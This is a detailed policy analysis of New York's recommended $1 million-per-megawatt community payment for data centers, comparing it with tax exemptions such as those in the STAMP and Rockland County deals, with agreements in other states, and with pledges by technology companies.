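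A similar proposal has stalled in Illinois. It would require developers to pay host communities annually, with each community setting the amount based on electricity use and the effect on local infrastructure. Negotiations broke down during the legislature's fall session, and CBS News' *Data center inaction* (2026) reports that advocates and industry hope to have new language by December 18. Until New York has such a law, its towns will have to get the money by contract.

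## Tax breaks and the net payment

A town can negotiate the full benchmark while New York's public bodies as a whole lose money on the project, because a developer may receive tax breaks worth more than it pays. The net payment is what a developer pays a community minus what public bodies forgo:

net payment = community payments − taxes forgone − value of discounted power.

Ordinary taxes that the developer pays in full count as neither a payment nor a tax break. The net payment can be positive for a town and negative for the state, because different bodies receive the payments and give the tax breaks.

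### Who pays for each subsidy

| Subsidy | What it covers | Who gives up the money |
|---|---|---|
| Sales tax exemption | servers, cooling equipment, building materials | the state (4 percent) and local governments (usually about 4 percent) |
| Property tax exemption | land and buildings | the county, town and school district |
| Mortgage recording tax exemption | the tax on registering a loan secured by the property | the state and local bodies |
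| Discounted public power | electricity from the New York Power Authority | the authority, and other businesses that could have used the power |

An industrial development agency can grant the first three, including the state's share. A separate provision of state tax law exempts equipment for data centers that host websites for customers.

With a property tax exemption, the agency usually negotiates a payment in lieu of taxes. The exemption is a subsidy only if this payment is lower than the normal tax, and the payment can be higher.

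The Power Authority awards cheap hydropower based on a company's capital investment and the number of jobs it creates, according to Investigative Post's *Data center wants subsidies of $6.4 million per job* (2026). For a data center running at full load, a discount of just under one cent per kilowatt-hour over 20 years would offset the entire recommended payment of $1 million per megawatt.

For most data centers, the sales tax exemption matters more. At a combined rate of 8 percent, it is worth more than the benchmark of $1 million per megawatt once a developer buys over $12.5 million in taxable goods per megawatt. A developer that builds only the shell may spend less than that. But by Jensen Huang's figures, Nvidia's share of the cost is $35 million per megawatt, and the tax on that share alone would be $2.8 million.

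### The STAMP proposal

The largest New York example is a 500 MW data center that the Dallas company Stream Data Centers wants to build in Genesee County. The site is the Science, Technology and Advanced Manufacturing Park (STAMP), a 1,250-acre industrial park in the rural town of Alabama.

The proposed tax breaks are almost three times the project's $500 million benchmark. In March 2026, the county's industrial development agency held a hearing on $1.43 billion in sales tax exemptions and $31 million in mortgage recording tax exemptions (Rivers, *Hearing on incentives for massive data center at STAMP shows strong opposition*, 2026). The data center would have 125 permanent employees, so the package comes to $11.7 million per job, the figure that PPG, a Buffalo research group, cited in its hearing comments, *We know a lot about bad tax breaks in Western New York* (2026).

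The state and local governments would each forgo $715.9 million in sales tax and $15.6 million in mortgage recording tax. The county and its only city, Batavia, would bear almost all of the local sales tax loss. The county treasurer told Investigative Post that Batavia gets 14 percent of local sales tax revenue, while the 20 towns and villages split a fixed $10 million a year. Alabama's share of that amount would be the same whether or not Stream paid sales tax.

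The table shows what would happen if Stream received the whole package and paid the full benchmark to the town. It compares this with the same project paying normal taxes and no benchmark.

| Public body | Taxes forgone | Benchmark received | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York State | $731.6 million | none | −$731.6 million |
| Genesee County | $615.7 million | none | −$615.7 million |
| City of Batavia | $100.2 million | none | −$100.2 million |
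| Town of Alabama | at most $15.6 million | $500 million | at least +$484.4 million |
| All four | $1,463.1 million | $500 million | −$963.1 million |

The town's row is a worst case, because it assigns the town the entire local share of the mortgage tax. The region's transit authority would also lose $6.2 million in revenue, according to rachbarnhart in *Let's Talk About STAMP*. Neither point changes the overall result, which is that the town would gain nearly half a billion dollars from a deal in which public bodies together give up almost $1 billion more than they receive. Even if the county took the whole $500 million, it would still be more than $100 million short.

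As far as the coverage shows, nobody has approved this package yet. Stream's first, smaller project at STAMP fell through in 2025 after the neighboring Tonawanda Seneca Nation sued over the environmental review. WAMC (2026) reported in July that the current version was still going through approvals and that the permit pause would likely affect it. The National Law Review interprets the order as temporarily barring environmental reviews of individual data centers. If that is right, the county agency cannot finish the review it needs before granting the exemptions.

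Stream is still pursuing the project. It agreed to buy land at STAMP from the hydrogen company Plug Power for $142 million, with the closing deadline moved back to March 31, 2027, according to WSHU's *Plug Power sells land to Stream Data Centers* (2026). On November 11, opponents were still asking the governor to stop the proposed data center, according to Global Justice Ecology Project's *Stop the STAMP Data Center on Seneca Land* (2026).

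### What Stream has offered

The county agency argues that the project would pay for itself. Agency president Mark Masse called it "generational revenue" (Rivers 2026, *Stream Data Center at STAMP offers 'generational revenue' for Genesee County*). In February, when the proposed tax breaks totaled about $800 million, he said Stream would have to pay $825 million in property and sales taxes to get them.

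The two figures are hard to compare. The $825 million appears to consist of $285 million in payments in lieu of taxes and $540 million in sales tax on electricity, both over 30 years. At 5 percent interest, those payments are worth about $410 million today, while Stream would receive most of its tax breaks during construction. Stream would also owe nearly all of the $825 million under normal tax rules.

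The offer got worse for the public between February and March. The project's estimated cost rose from $11.2 billion to $19.5 billion and the sales tax exemption nearly doubled, but the payments in lieu of taxes stayed at about $285 million.

Only a small part of those payments goes beyond normal taxes. In WKBW's *'Not being transparent'*, Masse said Stream would start by paying at 115 percent of the property's assessed value and raise the payments 2 percent a year. In February, Investigative Post put the average payment at $9.5 million a year, compared with a normal property tax of $8.6 million. The extra $0.9 million a year adds up to $27 million over 30 years. The town would also get a one-time $1.9 million under an incentive zoning agreement. The two amounts total about $58,000 per megawatt, or roughly 6 percent of the state's recommended $1 million.

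The agency's list of benefits includes two larger items. Stream would spend $268 million to complete the park's electrical infrastructure, but the data center would use 500 of the 600 MW available there, so this is mostly the cost of its own connection. Stream would also pay the agency a fee of about $146 million, which the agency says it would reinvest in economic development. That could benefit residents, and Masse has said the money could help build out the county's water system. But the fee also gives the agency a strong reason to approve the project. Critics raised this conflict in Investigative Post's *Genesee IDA has ‘conflict of interest’ in data center* (2026), because the agency is also leading the environmental review. The agency's spokesperson replied that any agency leading the review, including the state, would benefit from the project.

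The project would also use most of STAMP's power, which could otherwise go to factories with more workers. The tax figures do not include this loss. The Department of Environmental Conservation asked the agency to evaluate how a data center with about 120 jobs would help the park reach its goal of 9,000.

Stream dropped one subsidy, discounted hydropower. Investigative Post had expected the company to seek it, but by March the agency had said that Stream would not apply.

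### One job in Rockland County

The Rockland County Industrial Development Agency approved nearly $77 million in sales tax breaks in 2024 for the expansion of a JPMorganChase data center in Orangeburg. The bank promised one permanent job. Kinniburgh (2026) reports in *This Data Center Is Getting a $77 Million Tax Break*, published by the news site New York Focus, that nobody attended the public hearing. An official ended it after 20 minutes of silence, and the agency approved the deal two weeks later.

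The exemption covers $916 million in purchases, according to Reinvent Albany's *NY Taxpayers Spend $77M for One JP Morgan Data Center Job*. The state's 4 percent sales tax on those purchases would be $36.6 million. Kinniburgh's figure is $40 million, which probably includes the 0.375 percent sales tax for regional transit.

The benchmark payment would not have covered the tax breaks for the JPMorganChase expansion. Kinniburgh reports that the STAMP project is about ten times the size of the largest data center under development in Rockland County, which implies that the expansion needs no more than about 50 MW. At the full benchmark, the bank would have paid the community no more than about $50 million, at least $27 million less than public bodies gave up.

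Steven Porath, the agency's executive director, agrees that $76 million for one job would be "ridiculous" if jobs were all that mattered. He considers cost per job an outdated measure and points to an analysis showing more than $100 million in local economic benefits and 1,400 temporary construction jobs. *$77 Million for a Single Job* (Mellins, 2026) reports a much lower construction figure, 150 jobs, from a JPMorganChase spokesperson. The two figures may be counted differently. For example, the higher one may include everyone who works on the site at some point. The spokesperson also said that 70 of the bank's employees already worked there and that the bank had spent more than $80 million cleaning up the site, a former psychiatric hospital.

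Porath is right that jobs are a poor measure of what a data center contributes, but John Kaehny, the director of Reinvent Albany, points out that state law created these agencies to promote employment. The cleanup is also a weak argument for the 2024 tax break, because the bank already had a data center on the site and had received about $35 million in sales tax breaks for it. The better test is whether the bank would have expanded there without the tax break. Kinniburgh found that the bank's application explained only vaguely why it needed help, and the state comptroller has found that these agencies often fail to scrutinize such claims.

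Reinvent Albany blames the way the agencies earn their money. It calculates that the Rockland agency will collect at least $2.3 million from the deal, more than twice its annual operating budget. Porath says he does not think his office has ever considered salaries when approving a project.

### The governor's repeal plan

Hochul wants to end these tax breaks in 2027. When she signed the order on July 14, she said she would seek to repeal sales tax exemptions for data centers (Orleans Hub, *NY puts one-year moratorium on large-scale data centers*, 2026). The following week she clarified that her plan to end tax breaks would also cover incentives that local development agencies negotiate (French, *Hochul goes after tax incentives for data centers*, 2026). In October she said data center companies should not even ask for "a single tax break or a property tax abatement" (WAMC, *Gov. Hochul,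 with AOC and Pat Ryan*, 2026).

The legislature would have to pass the repeal, and the coverage leaves its scope unclear. French describes a plan for "large-scale" data centers. If that means 50 MW or more, as in the order, many projects like those in Rockland County could keep their exemptions. The repeal also might not affect deals that agencies have already approved, which would give developers a reason to get their exemptions before the law changes. None of the accounts mentions discounted power.

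A bill that Senator Rachel May and Assemblymember Anna Kelles introduced in the spring of 2026 would cap these agencies' subsidies at $500,000 per job and bar them for projects that use more than 100 MW. The STAMP project would get no subsidy, and the JPMorganChase expansion would have been limited to $500,000. The bill would also keep data centers from getting state-subsidized power.

Kaehny prefers a simpler rule barring local agencies from waiving state sales tax. This would stop county appointees from giving away state money, but it would leave the local half of the sales tax break in place. At STAMP, the remaining tax breaks would be worth about $747 million, almost $250 million more than the benchmark.

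A full repeal would help the state and the county more than the town. Stream would owe about $1.46 billion in taxes on top of any community payment, and the agency would have no exemption to bargain with. The town might then get less than the benchmark, even though the public as a whole would be much better off.

### Recycled subsidies

Reinvent Albany's complaint that companies recycle subsidies into local gifts fits the STAMP figures well. If Stream received the whole package and paid the full benchmark, it would return about 34 cents of each dollar in tax breaks to the host community and keep the rest. The state would fund half of the tax breaks, so taxpayers elsewhere in New York would help pay for local projects in the town of Alabama.

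Besides a ban on state sales tax breaks, Reinvent Albany wants each agency to set narrow limits on local tax breaks for data centers, in proportion to the jobs and other benefits they bring. Every dollar of discounted public power would reduce a project's other subsidies by a dollar. Data centers would also have to publish an itemized estimate of their state and local subsidies, then report each year on what they had received and whether they had kept their promises.

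The power rule is particularly useful because electricity discounts are easy to overlook. Disclosure would also help, but the Rockland hearing shows that publishing information is not enough. Kaehny told Mellins that residents need a single page showing the total, rather than hours of procedure.

### Whether projects would go elsewhere

Everything above assumes that the developer would build in the same place without the tax breaks. If it would not, the public bodies would never have collected the money they gave up. Christian Yunker, who chairs the Genesee County Legislature, told Investigative Post that the alternative to the proposed package was "no project, no jobs, no new revenue" because another community would offer the same benefits.

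The strength of this argument depends on how likely the developer is to leave. Let *R* be the revenue public bodies receive if they grant the exemption, *E* the taxes they forgo, and *p* the chance that the developer leaves if they refuse. Granting the exemption brings in *R*. Refusing it brings in an average of (1 − *p*) × (*R* + *E*), assuming that a developer that stays makes the same other payments. Granting is the better choice only if

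*p* > *E* / (*R* + *E*).

For STAMP, with the $500 million benchmark and $1.46 billion in forgone taxes, the chance would have to be above 75 percent. Counting the ordinary property and electricity taxes as revenue lowers the threshold to about 62 percent. For the state alone, the chance would have to be above 80 percent, because the state gets none of the benchmark or the property taxes. These figures leave out public costs such as road repairs, which would raise the thresholds.

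Yunker's argument is also a weak case for state support, because he said data centers would be built "throughout the state" whether people liked it or not. Genesee County has a reason to offer a tax break if Stream would otherwise build in another New York county, but the state benefits from helping to pay for it only if the ​exemption keeps the project in New York.

Some evidence suggests that sales tax affects where companies build. The Tax Foundation, a research group, found that a $5 billion data center could easily spend over $1 billion a year on equipment, which makes the tax a "significant" consideration (Fortune, 2026). This finding may overstate the tax's effect at STAMP, since Investigative Post reports that such exemptions in New York generally end after initial construction. Stream's exemption would still save it about 7 percent of the project's cost, enough to decide between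 two similar sites.

ProPublica reports that Yahoo and Microsoft stopped expanding their data centers in Washington State after officials ruled that they did not qualify for a tax break. Yahoo warned that it could move to Oregon, which has no sales tax. Stopping construction is costly, so the halt is better evidence than a threat alone that the companies would have left. But it does not prove this, because both companies also had a reason to put pressure on lawmakers.

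Other evidence suggests that companies choose sites first for power and land. Stream's site selection manager said that STAMP was attractive because it already had electricity, water and wastewater service. Pat Garofalo of the American Economic Liberties Project, which opposes such subsidies, told Investigative Post that companies need data centers and "will find a way to make it work". JPMorganChase was expanding on a site it already used, 25 miles from its headquarters. It could have built in New Jersey instead, but it would have lost the advantages of building next to its existing data center.

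The threat to leave New York is also getting weaker because developers have fewer generous states to move to. More than a dozen states are curtailing or rewriting their sales tax exemptions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Backlash Forces States to Rethink Generous Tax Break*. In October, three months after Hochul announced her repeal plan, the trade group Tech:NYC, whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, told WXXI News that it preferred her approach to the legislature's bill. However, the group's president was comparing the two pauses and may not have had taxes in mind.

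An exemption probably changes some decisions about where to build, especially between similar sites in different states. But the evidence is far from enough to show a 75 percent chance that Stream would leave, and the chance was probably much lower for an expansion like JPMorganChase's.

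## How the figure compares with other deals and other states

Hodgson Russ said the outline's amounts were well above those in typical host community agreements, but gave no figures. The firm may not have meant only data centers, since New York towns also sign such agreements for landfills and wind farms. For data centers, the statement is right and probably too mild. The benchmark is more than four times the highest rate that can be calculated for any deal in the table below, and more than ten times most of the others.

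The table leaves out ordinary taxes and spending on things the project itself needs, such as access roads, cooling water and screening. Entries marked "est." are estimates, because few developers publish both the payment and the capacity for a site.

| Deal | Status | Payments counted | Years | Megawatts | Per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York benchmark | recommended | varies with size | negotiable | any | $1,000,000 |
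| St. Louis, Missouri | conditional | $16 million | not given | 75 (est.) | $220,000 (est.) |
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa (QTS) | signed | up to $18 million | 20 | 175 to 290 (est.) | $62,000 to $103,000 (est.) |
| Alabama, New York (Stream, at STAMP) | offered | $29 million | 30 | 500 | $58,000 |
| Frederick County, Maryland (Catellus) | offered, then rejected | $101 million | 8 | 2,400 | $42,000 |
| El Paso, Texas (Meta) | signed | none | 35 | 1,000 | $0 |
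| Cedar Rapids, Iowa (Google) | signed | up to $36 million | 15 | not published | unknown |
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | signed | $20 million | 20 | not published | unknown |
| Festus, Missouri | signed, conditional on a tax break | $45 million | 10 | not published | unknown |
| Warrenton, Missouri | partly conditional on a tax break | $79 million | 15 | not published | unknown |
| Uinta County, Wyoming | conditional on a tenant | $68 million | mostly one payment | not published | unknown |
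| Hazle Township, Pennsylvania | offered | $165 million | 15 | not published | unknown |
| Savannah area, Georgia (OpenAI) | offered | $80 million | not given | not published | unknown |

The QTS estimate uses two methods. Nieland (2025), in *Cedar Rapids City Council OKs amended QTS development agreement*, reports that the developer QTS plans up to seven buildings of at least 300,000 square feet each, for about $1.75 billion. That budget would buy 175 MW at the $10 million per megawatt that Meta's campuses cost. At the power per square foot that the Maryland developer plans, the campus would draw about 290 MW.

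The St. Louis estimate uses only the second method. The developer there would pay $30 per square foot, or almost $16 million. A building packed with AI servers would draw more than 75 MW, which would lower the rate per megawatt.

### Deals with no published capacity

A deal can be compared with the benchmark even when the site's capacity is unknown. At $1 million per megawatt, an $18 million payment meets the benchmark only if the site draws 18 MW or less. For QTS, 18 MW would be under 3 MW for each very large building.

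Google's deal in the same city also falls short of the benchmark. The company will pay $400,000 a year per data center for 15 years, up to $6 million per building and $36 million in all, according to The Gazette. That would match the benchmark only if each building drew 6 MW or less. In Hazle Township, each of the 15 buildings would have to draw 11 MW or less.

Warrenton's $79 million would meet New York's benchmark for a 79 MW site. But the city is due to issue $85 billion in bonds for the project's equipment, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At Jensen Huang's prices, that would pay for well over 1,000 MW.

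The Uinta County and Savannah offers are harder to judge, because 68 MW or 80 MW would be a normal size for a data center. OpenAI's site is probably much larger. Mint's *Inside Big Tech’s frantic race to quell the growing backlash to AI* reports that OpenAI also promised up to $71 million in coding credits for local students. Those credits are worth less to a town than cash and cost OpenAI less than their face value.

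Some payments are gifts for a single project. *Want an Animal Shelter?* (Hoplamazian, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Oracle and other companies gave $10 million for a recreation center in Saline, Michigan. The data center nearby will cost $43 billion. By Huang's figures, that corresponds to a capacity of roughly 700 to 900 MW, so the gift comes to about $11,000 to $14,000 per megawatt.

The typical payment may be lower than the payments in the table, because developers advertise their generous offers and often keep other terms confidential.

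### The rejected Maryland package

The largest project in the table is the Frederick Digital Campus, on the site of a former aluminum smelter in Adamstown, Maryland. On September 1, 2026, Frederick County Executive Jessica Fitzwater announced that its developer, Catellus, would provide $110 million in community benefits. Frederick County's *Community Benefit Agreement Feedback* (2026) lists seven items, which add up to $111 million:

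- $40 million for a community center and recreational space;
- $30 million for an elementary school;
- $14.5 million for workforce training and technical education;
- $10.5 million to preserve farmland;
- $10 million for earth banks, planting and trails around the site;
- $5 million for community solar power;
- $1 million for a fire engine.

The table excludes the $10 million for the edges of the site because most of it would pay for screening the data centers from their neighbors. It also excludes a reclaimed-water system for cooling, which Catellus would have paid for too.

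The payment per megawatt depends on which capacity figure is used. Catellus' *Hyperscale Data Center Campus* lists 2,400 MW of power under development and 17.4 million square feet of approved buildings. At 2,400 MW, the payment is $42,000 per megawatt. The deal would have cut about 3.3 million square feet, and if power fell in proportion, the rate would rise to about $52,000. An earlier developer planned 1,080 MW, according to Data Center Frontier's *Quantum Loophole Expands its Vision for Massive Data Center Cities*, and at that capacity the rate would be $94,000. All three rates are less than a tenth of New York's recommended $1 million per megawatt, which would come to $2.4 billion for the campus at its full size.

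The Frederick agreement was still a draft. The executive had to accept it, the planning commission had to review it, and the county council had to hold a hearing and vote. However, Conduit Street's *Frederick Secures $110M Community Benefits Agreement for Data Center Campus* (2026) presented it as settled, and the Federation of American Scientists counted it as executed.

Fitzwater turned the agreement down on September 14 after hearing residents' concerns, according to *Frederick County Executive Rejected Proposed Deal With Data Center Developer* (Gibson, 2026). She also extended the county's pause on new data center applications from the end of December to July 1, 2027. The offer in Hazle Township was larger than the Maryland offer, although Tom's Hardware's *Maryland data center developers offer residents biggest-ever US community benefits package* described the Maryland offer on September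 14 as purportedly the largest yet.

In return for the money, the county would have frozen the campus's zoning for eight years, with a possible extension of up to five more years. During that time, it could have reduced what Catellus was allowed to build only through countywide health, safety or welfare rules. If the county broke the agreement, it might have had to return money and pay penalties.

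The rate is probably low because the county had little left to trade. It had already approved data centers on the site, and Catellus had protected rights on part of the land. Turning down the deal leaves those approvals in place but means giving up the smaller buildings and an 80 percent cut in drinking water use, unless the two sides negotiate again.

### Taxes change the comparison

Leaving out taxes is the right way to compare community payments, but it makes some hosts look worse off than they are. Catellus projects that the finished Frederick campus would bring the county about $215 million a year in taxes and fees. The benefits package was worth about half of one year's revenue from those taxes and fees.

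The projected revenue is almost $90,000 per megawatt each year. The New York benchmark, spread over 20 years in equal payments at 5 percent interest, is worth about $80,200 per megawatt a year. A county that collected its normal taxes from the campus could therefore receive slightly more than one that obtained the full benchmark and gave up those taxes. However, the $215 million is the developer's estimate for a completed campus, and the county might not receive that much for years.

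In Cedar Rapids, by contrast, QTS gets back 70 percent of its property tax for 20 years, plus 75 percent of the franchise fees the city collects on its electricity. The Federation of American Scientists estimates the property tax rebate at $529 million, so the $18 million community fund returns between 3 and 4 cents for each dollar of that rebate. By the federation's rule of thumb, a community fund should at least equal the taxes given up, so this one is more than $500 million short.

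The Brookings Institution named the Cedar Rapids agreements as a strong example, according to the *Comprehensive Plan on Data Centers* (2026), a page from New Jersey's economic development agency (NJEDA). City officials decide how to spend the money, and the companies can comment but have no veto. That is a good way to run a fund, but it does not make up for the fund's size.

El Paso gets the weakest deal in the table. Meta receives an 80 percent rebate on its city property tax, and the Federation of American Scientists values the city and county incentives at up to $550 million over all phases. The federation's comparison lists no community payment. In 2026, opponents tried to get the city council to end the agreement, but it refused.

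### What ten agreements contain

The Federation of American Scientists compared ten agreements between local governments and data center developers. It used Lancaster's as the baseline and obtained the other nine through public records requests. Most have titles such as "development agreement", which is one reason they are hard to find. The comparison covers only agreements the federation could get, so it cannot show what is typical nationally.

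The federation overcounts when it describes all ten deals as executed. Frederick County never signed its agreement, and some terms in St. Louis may still be under negotiation. Pima County, Arizona, has a memorandum under which the developer alone decides what to give.

The agreements most often cover money and legal terms. All ten address compliance with the law. Nine cover taxes, transparency, remedies for a breach, and transfers to a new owner. Eight mention public works, and eight mention financial contributions. Only six deal with energy use, six with water, and five with noise. Three mention lighting, and two mention electronic waste.

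These counts overstate what the developers have promised, because a deal can mention something without firmly committing the developer to it. Marysville, Ohio, is among the eight counted for public works, but the two sides agreed only to cooperate on roads in a "commercially reasonable manner". In DeKalb, Illinois, the developer may build water, sewer and road improvements but doesn't have to. If it does, the city has to maintain them. New York's advice on running costs is meant to prevent this problem.

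Noise is the most surprising gap, since the federation found it to be one of the three most consistent complaints about data centers. Only two of the ten agreements set a limit in decibels. The rejected draft in Frederick County set it at 55 decibels at the property line, and the agreement in Festus, Missouri, set it at 60 at a residential property line, which was already the limit in the city code.

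The federation's own summaries suggest that some of the agreements have binding employment requirements, although it concludes that none does. In Warrenton, the developer has to create 70 jobs with an average wage of at least $100,000 or make extra payments in place of tax. El Paso can reduce Meta's rebate if there are too few jobs, and the St. Louis terms include damages for hiring shortfalls. The agreements do seem to lack firm requirements to hire *local* workers.

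These deals have other weaknesses. DeKalb treats building plans as confidential and must let the company review public records requests and propose redactions. Developers can often transfer their obligations to another company without the host community's consent.

More towns might want to copy the buyout program in the Festus agreement. It lets owners of certain homes within 1,000 feet of the site sell, and it stays open until three years after the data center gets its occupancy permit. This directs help to the people with the most to lose, unlike equal checks for every household in a township. The city's $40 million in community payments and $5 million for a fire station are less secure because they depend on the developer getting a tax abatement.

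The federation also recommends that any tax break include a chance to renegotiate after five years, because a data center's value can rise quickly. The same reasoning applies to a community payment fixed for 20 years.

### The Micron precedent

New York's own precedent is the community investment fund tied to the chip plant Micron is building near Syracuse. Micron and the state announced the fund in October 2022 and aim for it to reach $500 million over about 20 years, with $250 million from Micron, $100 million from the state and $150 million from other public and private partners.

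Rob Simpson of CenterState CEO called the result "one of the largest community investment frameworks in the history of the country", but it provides little support for the figure of $1 million per megawatt. Micron plans to spend up to $100 billion on the plant, so its own share of the fund is about 0.25 percent of that. The same percentage of Stream's $19.5 billion project at STAMP would be about $49 million, or just under $100,000 per megawatt.

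Micron has said the plant will employ about 9,000 people, and in February 2026 the state launched a separate $150 million housing loan fund to prepare for the expected population growth. Harris Beach Murtha's *Central New York to See $150 Million for Housing Development* (2026) reports that Empire State Development put in $30 million and that Micron, banks and other partners supplied $120 million. Borrowers repay the money and the fund lends it out again. A data center with 125 workers would hardly affect the housing market once construction ended.

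The difference in jobs can justify a higher payment as well as a different list of uses. Micron's contribution is about $28,000 per promised job, while the benchmark at STAMP would be $4 million per job. Nobody seems to have calculated how much cash would make up for the missing jobs, and the amount can't be inferred from the Micron fund, which was not sized for that purpose.

The Micron precedent is more useful for showing how the negotiation worked. The state had large tax credits to offer Micron, in addition to the policy framework that Simpson praised. A town that follows the new framework may have nothing comparable to offer, particularly if Governor Hochul succeeds in repealing tax breaks for data centers.

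### Five state approaches

New York is the only one of the five states below that recommends a price. The others rely on incentives, technical help or proposed legislation.

| State | Approach | What is binding | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | a price per megawatt for localities to seek | nothing, until a developer signs an agreement | published in September |
| Pennsylvania | certification in return for state support | conditions on developers that apply | open for permit help; the tax link needs a new law |
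| New Jersey | guidance, templates and technical help | agreements required under two incentive programs | in place since August |
| Massachusetts | a statement of expectations | only existing laws and permits | published; a guide for municipalities is due |
| Illinois | annual payments set by each community | would bind developers if enacted | not passed |

Pennsylvania's Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID) standards apply only to developers that want state support. These developers apply for certification and explain how they will protect energy affordability, involve the community, support workers and limit environmental harm. Wescoe (2026), in *Governor releases GRID standards to control data center development*, reports that certified projects can use a program for faster permits.

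The tax exemption would be a stronger incentive. Governor Josh Shapiro wants only certified data centers to get Pennsylvania's sales tax exemption, which the state expects to cost more than $517 million a year by 2030–31. The state could then take back some or all of the tax benefit from a developer that broke its promises. That would be a more practical penalty than anything in New York's framework, but the legislature has to approve it, and there is no sign that it has.

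New Jersey focuses on the shortage of expertise in small towns. Its economic development agency runs a help desk that assists municipal officials with grid filings, water projections and developers' tax estimates. It also offers a model agreement from one of its incentive programs that towns can adapt for data centers. Under that program and another, developers of projects costing $10 million or more generally have to sign a community benefits agreement with the municipality or county. Outside those programs, a town has to persuade the developer to sign one, as in New York.

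New Jersey's help might be more useful to a small town than a recommended figure, because a town that understands a developer's power request can work out what to ask for. With only the figure, it may not notice if the developer understates its power demand.

Massachusetts' *Healey-Driscoll Administration Statement of Expectations for Responsible Data Center Development* says that developers, especially those seeking the state's sales tax exemption, should pay the full cost of their energy and grid connection and obtain enough clean energy to meet all of their demand. It also tells municipalities to avoid nondisclosure agreements, while New York only recommends limiting them. The statement notes that some of its aims need new legislation.

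The Massachusetts statement also takes a clear position on what community money is for, which Reinvent Albany and New York State dispute. Under the statement, a developer should first repair the harm it causes and then provide "tangible benefits that exceed required mitigations", which keeps a town from counting a sewer upgrade as a gift. But the statement gives no dollar figure, so a developer could claim to meet it with a very small contribution.

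In Illinois, a bill that Senator Ram Villivalam filed during the fall session proposes annual payments from data centers. The payments would depend partly on electricity use, so a growing data center would presumably pay more without a new negotiation. Villivalam also sponsors the POWER Act, a broader bill on data centers' energy and water use.

Neither Illinois bill has passed. Governor JB Pritzker's office told Capitol News Illinois that the shorter bill did not match his principles, and the POWER Act's House sponsor said "everything" remained unresolved. The data center industry says it already makes such payments voluntarily. If legislators agree on new language, they could still vote on it before the new General Assembly takes office in January.

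New York could also get a binding program, if Hochul signs the Responsible Data Center Development Act.

### What the technology companies promised

The largest developers have made their own offers as opposition has grown. A Quinnipiac University poll in October found that 71 percent of Americans would oppose an AI data center in their community, up from 65 percent in March, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon promises more local funding and less secrecy around data centers*. Later that month, President Trump urged the companies to pay people and communities a "dividend" if they wanted data centers to be popular.

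Los Angeles Times' *AI data centers turn politically toxic as tech giants court skeptical communities* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes what four of them had promised by late October:

- Amazon pledged $1 billion over five years, cleaner backup generators and more disclosure of energy and water use. It said it no longer requires nondisclosure agreements with governments.
- Meta set up a $1 billion fund in August for communities where it has data centers. It was still reviewing its use of nondisclosure agreements.
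- Google said its spending on local programs would reach $1 billion by the end of 2027. It also promised to pay full property taxes on the land and buildings of all new campuses.
- Microsoft said it would forgo a couple of local tax breaks and had stopped requiring nondisclosure agreements.

At New York's rate, $1 billion for local programs would cover only 1,000 MW, so Meta could spend its entire fund on the El Paso campus alone. The three pledges together would cover 3,000 MW, about 5 percent of the data center capacity under construction in the United States. Google's total also seems to include money it has already spent.

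Meta's fund is still much larger than the company's earlier community grant program, which gave out about $94 million. But Meta plans up to $145 billion in capital spending in 2026, and the whole fund is less than 1 percent of that.

Google's tax promise may be worth more to a host community than its fund, because it applies to every new campus and continues each year. But the promise does not cover sales tax on servers, and at STAMP the sales tax exemption accounts for almost all of the proposed tax breaks.

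Tax revenue can also reach residents in ways that look like company gifts. In Richland Parish, Louisiana, construction of Meta's data center raised sales tax collections, which paid for teacher bonuses of up to $50,000, according to Mint. Hoplamazian writes, less precisely, that the teachers got $50,000 bonuses from Meta.

The promises on secrecy could help towns without burdening the companies much, but developers often handle the early negotiations for technology companies. Amazon says only that it will try to keep a developer's nondisclosure agreement from limiting what Amazon or a government can say. Kathryn Hoffman, whose environmental group has sued over two possible Google data centers in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that she had seen more public relations from Google but no more disclosure of critical details.

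None of the four companies has promised a specific amount per megawatt, and a national pledge does not entitle any one town to a share. A New York town that wants some of Amazon's or Meta's billion dollars would still have to get the amount written into its own agreement.

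## Arguments for and against a statewide figure

The case for publishing a figure is that a town bargaining alone will probably settle for too little. It depends on three premises:

1. Towns know less than developers about what a project is worth and what other places have obtained.
2. Towns compete for projects, so each has a reason to accept less than its neighbors would.
3. A common minimum keeps towns from underbidding one another.

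Governor Hochul made the first point in July, when she said the state would give communities "a whole list of things you should be asking for", according to a transcript in Grabien's *Kathy Hochul Issues Statewide Moratoriums for Data Centers*. The other two premises are less explicit. Hope Knight of Empire State Development called for "shared standards" in September, which implies something similar, but the coverage quotes no state official on underbidding.

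### What towns do not know

Portland, in Chautauqua County, is good evidence for the first premise. The town board gave its "general approval" in March after Supervisor Richard Lewis talked to the landowner and concluded that a data center would help the town by paying taxes. Board member Tammy Thompson later told residents that she had supported the idea while "not knowing much about what the data center does", according to WKBW's *Portland Town Board addresses confusion and concern over proposed data center*. Nobody had filed an application, and Lewis said the process was at "step negative one".

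The benchmark would have given the board something besides taxes to ask about, but to apply it the board would have needed to know the project's size in megawatts. Thompson mentioned an $11 billion project. It could be about 200 MW if the price included AI chips, or 1,100 MW if it covered mainly the buildings and power equipment. The benchmark would be $200 million in the first case and $1.1 billion in the second.

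A recommended total would help a committee like the one in Lysander more than another list of ideas would. That committee drew up a wish list in July but mostly did not know how much to ask for. It suggested that the developer offer to buy homes within "xxx feet" of the site and pay into an emergency fund for damaged wells, but it left the distances blank. One of the few items with a number is an escrow equal to 20 percent of the value of nearby homes, to compensate owners if prices fall.

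However, a published price does not solve the problem of secrecy. In The Dalles, Oregon, officials said data center revenue helped hold a 2025 water-rate increase to 7 percent instead of 35 percent. But the amounts of water were redacted from the agreements as trade secrets, which made residents suspicious of a deal that may have been good for them, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *How Communities Are Bargaining With Big Tech Over Data Centers*. A developer also knows how much it could pay and still make a profit, which the town cannot learn from a flat rate.

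### Whether towns still compete

The second premise is weaker than it used to be. More than 500 states, counties and localities had passed a moratorium or temporary ban by September, according to Tom's Hardware. In one of them, East Fishkill in Dutchess County, the town board adopted a three-year moratorium in June that headed off a 1,000 MW proposal, WAMC's *Gov. Hochul, with AOC and Pat Ryan, says not a 'single tax* (2026) reports. That project would have brought $1 billion at the benchmark rate. But the board acted before the state published its figure, so the case does not show whether the money would have changed any votes.

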